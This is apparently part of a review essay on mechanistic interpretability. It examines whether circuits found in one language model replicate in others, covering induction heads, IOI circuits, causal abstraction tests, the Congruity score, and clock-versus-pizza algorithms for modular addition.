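In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested a set of roles across model families. They gave models random tokens arranged in repeating chunks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". In the second chunk "c" is followed by "a", and in the third by "b". Attending to every token that has followed "c" is therefore not enough for an induction head to predict the next one, so the head has to take the current chunk into account.

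In three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, they found induction heads in later layers that learn to do this as the sequence goes on. They traced the ability to what they call context matching heads. A head qualifies if a linear classifier trained on its output predicts with more than 85% accuracy whether the current chunk is the same type as the previous one. Ablating these heads sharply reduced both the model's accuracy and the induction heads' attention to the right tokens. Ablating the same number of random heads did much less harm.

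Saanum and colleagues then reran part of the study on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. All four models had adaptive induction heads and context matching heads, and ablating the context matching heads had similar effects. Because they applied the same definitions and 85% threshold to each model, this is a cleaner test than adjusting the labels for each new model.

The replication in the other four models left out the experiment that comes closest to testing a single connection. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating one context matching head, 13.4, almost completely removed the preference of induction head 14.3, in the next layer, for tokens from the right chunk, although head 14.3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The replication instead ablated all the context matching heads at once, which shows that the induction heads depend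 on the group without showing by what path. The control heads were also an easy comparison, because the random draw excluded heads from which the classifier could read the chunk type with more than 55% accuracy.

Head 13.4 also shows that roles can overlap. It always attends to the previous token, so its attention pattern makes it a previous-token head. A researcher who looked only for previous-token heads would find it but miss its role in this task.

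Gao and Gao's more detailed study compared Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which come from different model families. Their prompts list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In their account, writer heads in the middle layers store the class of each sentence at its label. Reader heads in the upper layers then find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them to the output.

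One experiment tested where the label's identity is stored by swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt and patching activations from the swapped prompt into the original. Patching the label tokens' keys and values at every layer reversed the answer in all three models. Gao and Gao point out that this is no evidence for the circuit, because the same patch would work in any transformer. The two prompts differ only at the labels, so replacing everything that other tokens can attend to there is equivalent to running the swapped prompt. Identical results in two models count towards replication only if a model without the circuit could have given a different result.

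Patching only certain layers is more informative. In Qwen, patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the change. In SmolLM3, patching both keys and values in the same layers reproduced 53%. Both models have the role, but in SmolLM3 a larger share of the effect depends on something outside those layers.

A test that examines heads one at a time can miss the writer heads. About 20 heads share the role, and none carries more than 5% of the effect. Ablating six named writers had no more effect than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Gao and Gao tested the group as a whole. If they had required each head to have a clear effect of its own, as in the Pythia study, they might have concluded that the role does not exist.

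### Models without attention heads

The functional standard also applies where a structural match is impossible. Mamba, for example, is a language model without attention heads. Each layer keeps a running state, a fixed-size summary of the text so far, and updates it at every token. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the current token with the few tokens before it.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer and training data. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen B follow A should predict B when A appears again. In a transformer, a previous-token head stores information about A at the position of B, and an induction head later finds it there.

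To look for the same steps in Mamba, they replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time, with the state from a prompt in which a different token had followed the first A. In layer 17 of 24, this lowered the logit for B by 8 to 10, depending on the distance between the two As. In layer 20 it lowered the logit by at most 2, and most other layers had little effect. They traced the information in layer 17 back to the convolution, which combines A and B before they enter the state. The convolution therefore has the same role as the previous-token head, and the state has the same role as the induction head.

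They concluded that the two models implement the same induction algorithm, except that Mamba stores the pair one token later, at the position after B. They acknowledge that they did not measure the circuits' similarity quantitatively, so their conclusion depends on judging the one-token delay to be a minor difference.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to recall pairs. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then "C", the model should answer "3". They corrupted the key (here "C"), restored the original activation at a single position between the first and second layers, and measured the probability of the right answer. In all but the narrowest transformer, restoring the activation at the value ("3") brought the probability back to almost 100%, as induction predicts. In the largest Mamba model, doing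 so gave only 5%, whereas restoring it at the final "C" gave 90%. On this evidence, Mamba looks up the answer in a single step and does not use induction.

Arora and colleagues then intervened inside the layer and reversed their conclusion. The convolution was already carrying the key's information forward, although it delivered that information to the value token itself in only one of the trained models. This fits the one-token delay in the larger model. Most of these Mamba models have the role if it is defined as joining the key to the value before the question appears, but not if it is defined as storing the key at the value token.

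The choice of components also matters. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes the IOI circuit as connections between whole layers at particular tokens. Nearly every earlier layer connects to layer 39, the hub, at each of the names. With so many inputs, layer 39 could be performing several IOI roles, and a graph of whole layers cannot separate them.

### Whether role labels are too loose

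Critics of the functional standard can argue that two heads may share a label without doing the same thing. Labels also vary within a single model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to heads from their attention patterns and found that 77 to 87% of heads kept the same label from one draw of inputs to another. A similar rate of disagreement between two models, 13 to 23%, is therefore weak evidence that their circuits differ.

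A head can also keep the same role while reading different signals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined name mover 9.9 on IOI prompts with the two names in different orders. The head played the same role in both cases, but the signals it read had negative cosine similarity, meaning that they pointed in partly opposite directions. The label "name mover" describes what the head writes but doesn't specify which signals control it. Two models could therefore both have name movers that are controlled by different signals.

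The most direct challenge comes from *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026). Researchers often assign a role to a head when ablating it harms the task, a simple classifier can read task information from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke asked whether a head that passes all three tests carries the computation. If it does, moving its activation into a prompt for a different computation should change the answer accordingly.

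The test covered three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88 nats on clock-time questions and by at most 0.49 on other kinds of question. (A drop of 1 nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. By the usual criteria, this head has a role in time arithmetic.

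Quirke then took the head's activation from a prompt that asks for a time to be added and inserted it into a matched prompt that asks for one to be subtracted. This raised the log-probability of the addition problem's answer by 1.21 nats, which would have seemed to confirm the head's role if there had been no control. But in the control, an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34 nats. The head was carrying general information about the source prompt and nothing specific to addition.

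Quirke highlights eight heads or groups of heads as needed during the prompt, but none of them passed this test. Some had almost no effect, some pushed the answer the wrong way, and others did no better than the controls. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

Quirke leaves open whether these models have a transferable computation. The method detected a known task signal in Qwen when the prompt left the task open, raising success from 27% to 80%. But the signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, and the heads were tested in this harder situation. The computation might also lie in MLP blocks or be spread over many heads.

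The result applies to the strong claim that a head carries the requested computation. A name mover has a more limited job, and Quirke did not test the IOI heads. Still, the first two kinds of evidence are close to those that Saanum and colleagues used to identify context matching heads. It is therefore safer to describe their replication as showing that both models have heads from which the context can be read and on which the task depends, than as showing that these heads compute the context.

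Role claims can survive this kind of control. When Gao and Gao replaced one of the labelled sentences with a sentence of the other class, patching the resulting keys at the label tokens moved the answer. When they used a different sentence of the same class and length, no patch moved it by more than 0.06 nats. The label tokens therefore pass on the class of the sentence, not general information about the prompt. However, Gao and Gao patched the inputs of many heads together, while Quirke patched one to five heads.

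Quirke also tried to repeat one negative result in a second model. In Qwen, adding a direction that distinguishes plus from minus never produced the other operation's answer on problems such as (a + b) × c, in 32 trials each way. The corresponding test in Llama broke down before the intervention, so Quirke counted it as evidence neither for nor against and made no claim about Llama. Replication studies need the same rule, because a broken test in the target model also produces no effect, which researchers could easily mistake for a circuit's failure to transfer.

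## The case for comparing algorithms instead of circuits

The algorithmic standard drops the functional standard's requirement that the target model have heads that fill each role. Two models match if they compute the same intermediate results and use them in the same way, whether a result sits in one head, in twenty heads or in an MLP block. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) gives the software example of breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all the neighbours of a point and then all of their neighbours. One programmer may write it with a linked list and another with a queue. The compiled code can look very different, but both programs run the same algorithm.

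Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that if a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could apply an explanation of the small model to the large one, even if the individual heads do not carry over.

### Swapping a variable between two prompts

The usual test of whether a network implements an algorithm comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple description of a system captures the causal structure of a more detailed one. Researchers write the algorithm as a few variables, each computed from earlier ones, and look for activity in the network that corresponds to each variable. The network implements the algorithm if changing that activity has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. In an early application, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tested whether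 models that classify how two sentences are logically related first compute the relation between the sentences' object phrases.

A simple algorithm for IOI has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second name occurs twice. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

| Run | Prompt | Name that occurs twice | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | First | Mary |
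| Source | "Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" | Second | Anna |
| Base, with the variable from the source | "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Second | John |

The last row is an interchange intervention, in which the algorithm runs on the base prompt but its variable takes its value from the source prompt. To do the same in the network, the experimenter copies the activity that supposedly holds the variable from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the output changes to "John". This is activation patching with a precise prediction. Because "John" is not the right answer to either prompt, the test can distinguish the predicted effect from two alternatives. The output would be "Anna" if the copied activity carried the source prompt's answer, and "Mary" if it had no effect.

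Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Like an overlap score, it needs a baseline. When the variable has the same value in both prompts, the swap should change nothing. If half the pairs are like this, copying activity that has no effect would still score 0.50 in a model that performs the task perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes the extreme case, in which the base and source are the same prompt and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

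A network rarely keeps a variable in a separate set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore learns a rotation of the activations that puts the variable on a few of the new axes, choosing the rotation with the highest interchange intervention accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that is given two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. Researchers could not match groups of the network's neurons to the expected algorithm, but the algorithm fitted once they rotated the activations.

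Researchers can compare two language models by running the same test on each. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compares networks more directly, by moving a variable's value from one into the other. The method learns a rotation for each network, copies the relevant dimensions across in both directions, and checks whether the receiving network behaves as it should with the new value. Model stitching, an older technique, translates one network's activations for use in another, but only in one direction. Grant cites work that successfully stitched together networks trained on quite different tasks, so successful stitching is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. Grant's own method did detect differences between recurrent networks trained on counting tasks, showing that the way a network encodes numbers can depend on the task.

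### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers have to propose an algorithm before they can test for it, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that no systematic method exists for choosing candidates. Sun and Toneva try to avoid proposing one by asking whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They call this relation interpretive equivalence. Two algorithms are equivalent in this sense if every network that implements one also implements the other.

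Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so their procedure, Congruity, samples a few:

1. Find components of each model that don't matter for the task, and make variants of the model by altering them. The variants should still run the same algorithm.
2. Take two variants of model A and two of model B, and record their activations on the same inputs.
3. Check whether a variant of A is closer to the other variant of A than to a variant of B. Then do the same starting from B. The distance is the error left when a linear map predicts one network's activations from the other's, in both directions.
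4. Repeat this n times, which gives 2n comparisons, and count how often the variant of the same model is the closer one. Call this count s.

The score is:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models share an algorithm, their variants should be mixed together, so the variant of the same model should be closer in only about half of the comparisons. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. Congruity is 1 if the variant of the same model is closer in 10 of them, 0.5 if it is closer in 15, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

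Because the formula adds the two directions together, it can miss a clear difference between the groups. Suppose the variants of A are almost identical and the variants of B are scattered widely around them. Every variant of A is closest to the other variant of A, but every variant of B is closer to A than to the other variant of B. The count is then 10 out of 20 and the congruity is 1, even though the two groups are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the difference.

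Sun and Toneva first tried the procedure on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs to determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. They produced 100 networks from each program, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, all at least 96% accurate.

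Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between that group and the two programs that look for duplicates. The score therefore separated very different algorithms almost perfectly, and was intermediate for algorithms with a step in common. But the conditions were favourable, because Sun and Toneva had trained each set of 100 networks to respond to interventions in the same way as the original program. Language models get no such training, so two of them could share an algorithm and still have less similar activations.

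### The scores for GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known IOI circuit with those heads' outputs on a prompt with the names swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B is equivalent to Pythia-160M on this task, so interpreting the smaller one would be enough.

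The gap is large, but it could have causes other than a difference in algorithm. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and layer arrangement, any of which could make activations easier to predict within a family than across families. The variants also differ less from one another than those in the calibration, because they all keep the original model's weights. A better test would include two models from different families that are known to share an algorithm, or two from the same family that are known not to.

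Another of their experiments suggests that the score partly reflects which model is being studied. They compared GPT-2 naming parts of speech with GPT-2 predicting the next token of ordinary text, and congruity across all tokens was 0.48. These are quite different tasks, yet the score was much higher than for IOI across two model families. The IOI set-up was different, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

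It is also unclear whether the score between GPT-2 and Pythia should have been low. Sun and Toneva treat the low score as correct because they read earlier work as showing that Pythia uses a different IOI circuit from GPT-2. But Tigges and colleagues considered the differences small, and if they are right, 0.13 is too low. Pythia models can also score high with each other despite differences that matter for an explanation. An explanation carried over from Pythia-160M to the larger models would leave out their duplicate-token heads.

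Another objection is that Congruity depends on circuits researchers have already found. In the IOI experiment, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuit analyses to decide which heads to alter. They reply that the procedure does not need a minimal circuit, only a set of components that each make no difference when removed, which patching can find quickly. This makes the method less work, and researchers still avoid the laborious step of working out what each head does. But testing one component at a time could make backup name movers, or the writer heads that Gao and Gao studied, look unimportant. The variants would then alter part of the mechanism that Congruity is supposed to hold fixed.

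### Maps that can find any algorithm

A more basic objection to causal abstraction concerns the translation from activations to variables, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues call an alignment map in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They prove that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, researchers can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that activations in every layer can produce any output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

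The result is less surprising if one thinks of the map as a lookup table. Each layer's activations identify the prompt, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and move the activations to a state that produces it. Anyone relying on the test would then attribute the map's computation to the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the one-variable IOI algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With flexible non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained networks. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI at around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map was almost perfect from the start. The accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's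 own and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. High accuracy in a target model is therefore evidence of replication only if the same search fails on an untrained copy of that model.

One reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that their non-linear map failed when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets an experimenter control the output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tested, which a lookup table cannot do. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, includes a check of this kind. Its private IOI test set contains names and objects absent from the public data.

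Another reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Later layers can easily read information stored linearly, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also found the results for rotations more believable, but admitted they could not justify this intuition formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that part of the score came from the map.

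*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose a model's activations contain one direction that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, and another that pushes the next verb towards singular or plural. The model never connects the two, but a linear map can define a "variable" that mixes them. Copying this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man also shifts the activations along the verb direction, and the model changes from "is" to "are". The experiment would seem to show that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

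A trained map produced this effect in Pythia-1B, including on sentences held out from training. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, adding a linear adjustment of two dimensions.

The same thing happened with an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a one if the last digits add up to more than 9. Using the same kind of map in Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found two dimensions that appeared to hold this carry, since swapping it between problems changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing both dimensions left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. So the model hardly seems to depend on them, although the paper notes that other components could have compensated. Plain rotations had failed to find the carry,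 so a stricter limit on the map would have prevented this mistake. The paper proves that rotations can also produce such false variables, but only under more demanding conditions.

To show that an algorithm replicates in a target model, researchers need more than success on held-out prompts of the same kind. They also need to show that the model gets worse at the task when they remove the dimensions said to hold the variable. As a further control, they can search for an algorithm that the model cannot be using, such as choosing the verb by the subject's gender. If that search also succeeds, the score for the proposed algorithm is little evidence that the model uses it.

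### Clocks, pizzas and the level of description

Even a well-controlled test can show whether two models share an algorithm only at the level of detail at which researchers describe it. The best-known dispute over this level of detail involves modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as when five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Small networks trained on this task place each number a on a circle at an angle ka, where the frequency k sets the angle between consecutive numbers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, distinguished two algorithms that start from this circle.

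In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies its inputs in a way that adds the two angles, which gives a point at angle k(a + b). In the pizza algorithm, it averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, in line with half the total angle, and the network then doubles that angle. Zhong and colleagues note that the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy for these networks to compute, whereas the clock needs multiplication. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza algorithm's score for each possible answer c, and the clock's score lacks its first factor:

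clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and this factor is zero. The network then gets no information from that frequency and has to rely on others, whereas a network using the clock algorithm can still use that frequency.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each neuron in these networks responds to a group of possible answers that lie close together at its frequency, and the network singles out the right answer by combining several frequencies. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm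 of the modulus, the number at which counting starts again from zero. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks without attention, with up to four layers.

At this level, a clock network and a pizza network match. McCracken and colleagues still accept that the two can compute their features through very different circuits, just as two programs can implement breadth-first search differently. A follow-up with several of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), studied all the neurons behind each learned representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits. It goes further and concludes that the two network designs behind the clock and pizza accounts produce equivalent representations, and so do not lead to distinct circuits.

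The difference matters only for some uses of the comparison. A researcher who wants to predict which sums will produce a network's least certain outputs needs to know whether its scores depend on a − b, and can measure this directly. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn for a larger modulus.

Researchers have to choose the level at which two models must match. Sun and Toneva prove that if a match at any level counts, two models with the same outputs are always equivalent, because both fit a description that just pairs each input with its output. Researchers set the level in Congruity through the alterations they allow when making variants, and in a test based on interchange interventions through the variables they choose. GPT-2 small and Pythia might well match on IOI if the only variable is which name occurs twice, but they would not if another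 variable is which name the copy-suppression heads push down. Researchers who choose the variables after seeing the results could therefore report either verdict, so the variables need to be fixed before the target model is tested.

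## Whether different wiring shows a different mechanism

Two circuits can have different wiring even when the model computes the answer in the same way. The searches may have found different parts of one mechanism, or the model may have several routes that do the same job. Different wiring therefore rules out a structural match but not a functional one. Most of the evidence comes from comparing circuits within one model, where researchers don't need a rule for pairing components and can run one circuit in place of another.

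### Overlap and faithfulness can disagree

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested whether the overlap between two circuits predicts how well one performs the other's task. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured its overlap with the other circuits and its faithfulness on the other tasks.

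Across pairs of tasks, the faithfulness of one task's circuit on the other task correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. Some correlation is inevitable, because circuits with almost nothing in common are bound to fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones to succeed. At moderate overlap, the amount of overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit's faithfulness on the capital task was 0.61, but the capital circuit's faithfulness on the category task was only 0.2. The circuits for two variants of a task that asks for a larger number had a similar overlap, 0.64, and worked well on each other's prompts.

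One reason is that the category circuit is much larger, so it can cover more of what another task needs. Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it does not capture this difference. Another reason is that some edges matter far more than others. On subject–verb agreement, a fast search method gave too little weight to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, and the circuits it found were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The Jaccard score counts this edge the same as any other. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting edges by importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits.

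Different wiring sometimes accompanies a real difference in function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* includes two variants of a task in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct must remember which items belong together. The circuits found for the two variants overlap by 0.46. On the second variant, its own circuit reached 93% faithfulness, while the first variant's circuit reached only 39%. The second variant's circuit also failed to transfer to the first variant, by more than resampling noise could explain.

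Groups of heads that overlap little between two circuits can still be partly interchangeable. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares the heads a model uses when a text describes what is in a box with those it uses when the text describes something new being put there. One group of heads overlapped little between the two circuits. Yet when the experimenters patched each group from one circuit into the other, this group was the best at keeping the right objects among the model's top predictions.

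### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again. The model should then repeat the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture. For each of the five conditions, they drew three samples and searched for a circuit in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The search tested edges one at a time and removed those that barely affected the output.

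The 75 circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, and the difference was larger than chance would explain. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

To test whether the different wiring reflected a different mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. If the added edges were specialised, they should mainly help with that band. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Across all five models, the figure was between 81% and 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

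Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, however, the edges common to all five kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. Requiring every important edge to appear in all five conditions would therefore exclude most of a working mechanism.

The experimenters also ran a test that did not depend on the extracted circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on a prompt from another band. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output then followed the other prompt in at least 94% of cases.

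To check that their tests could detect a different mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, copying a word from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. A cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer score of −0.06.

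The control shows that the method can distinguish two very different mechanisms, but not that it would detect a smaller change, such as the missing duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M. Whole circuits also transferred unevenly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits for more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, 94 to 99% of the benefit transferred, and the unevenness reversed in four of the five models.

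### Thousands of circuits for one IOI task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task and varied the search objective, the kind of ablation, the counterfactual prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt template and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations in a preregistered grid, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%.

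Mahale also recorded which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale's kappa was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale presents this result as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, arguing that if the searches were picking from a set of interchangeable circuits, those circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

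The median overlap of 4% is weak evidence about whether the circuits rely on different edges, because the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit cannot have an overlap above 0.1% with a 10,000-edge one, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. Given the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, the median overlap would be only 5% even if every larger circuit contained every smaller one.

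Circuit size also affects the agreement figure. A third of the circuits have 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, which is the rate expected from choosing between the two names at random. Because these circuits cannot do the task, a pair of them is not evidence that the model has two ways of doing it.

Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest and most accurate circuits, which is harder to dismiss. But at about 95% accuracy, kappa depends on very few prompts. If two circuits each fail on 5 of 100 prompts and share no failures, kappa is −0.05, and a single shared failure raises it to 0.16. The result suggests that accurate circuits make different mistakes, which could happen if they share a main mechanism but omit different minor parts.

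Another of Mahale's results holds up better. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short description of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The most common description (41%) placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28%) mainly in late layers. Among circuits of the same size, descriptions that gave only the layers still disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches find real structure, but a reasonable change of settings can reverse a basic claim about where the behaviour is located.

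### How far the two studies conflict

The agreement rates in the two studies are more alike than they appear. In the Pythia models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts, and the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. If their errors were independent, two circuits with 88% accuracy would agree on 79% of prompts, and two with 96% would agree on 92%. The Pythia circuits may therefore have made unrelated mistakes too. The case that they share a mechanism depends on the transfer tests and the residual-stream swaps, which Mahale did not repeat.

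The studies also compared different kinds of circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used one search method, tuned so that its circuits kept most of the model's accuracy. Mahale included many methods and many circuits that barely work. Neither study shows whether faithful circuits found by different methods are interchangeable. There is some reason to doubt that they are. A second method Bayat Makou and colleagues tried recovered only 2 to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for their main method with circuits of the same size.

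Different wiring is weak evidence of different mechanisms if both circuits are faithful and come from the same method, and hardly any evidence otherwise. A comparison between models therefore needs to use the same method on both.

### Shared wiring can also say little

High overlap can also mislead when the shared components matter for almost every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani propose checking whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same components recur across prompts, and specific, meaning that it matters more for its own task than for others.

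They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each prompt they took the top 10% of components, and they defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers. To measure specificity, they subtracted the average harm from ablating other tasks' circuits from the harm of ablating the task's own circuit. They did this with two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, for whole components and for individual MLP neurons:

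| Measure | Method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity (extra loss of accuracy) | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity (extra loss of accuracy) | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task, since ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appeared from one prompt to the next.

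The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The choice of method therefore affected the result more than the choice of task. Part of the difference arises because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which many tasks share.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. If two models both rely on MLP blocks for almost every task, their IOI circuits could match closely without sharing anything specific to IOI.

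Li and Subramani consider a more favourable reading, in which models reuse general-purpose operations and the shared core is worth studying for its own sake. A match between two models' shared cores would then be a real finding, but about general machinery. Addition was an exception to the pattern. Ablating the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A match in those components would be much stronger evidence about how two models add.

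### Many valid circuits in one network

A network may not have a single correct circuit. If the usual criteria accept several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, the explanation is non-identifiable, and no amount of data will show which is right.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. When every possible subnetwork was run alone, 85 solved the task perfectly. On average, each of these had 536 possible interpretations of which logical operations its neurons performed. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

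These networks are tiny, and they had fewer explanations when they learned up to four tasks at once. Language models learn far more tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than the toy results suggest. The test was also lenient, since a subnetwork only had to give the right outputs. Hanna and colleagues expect that circuits that are both faithful and complete would be close to unique.

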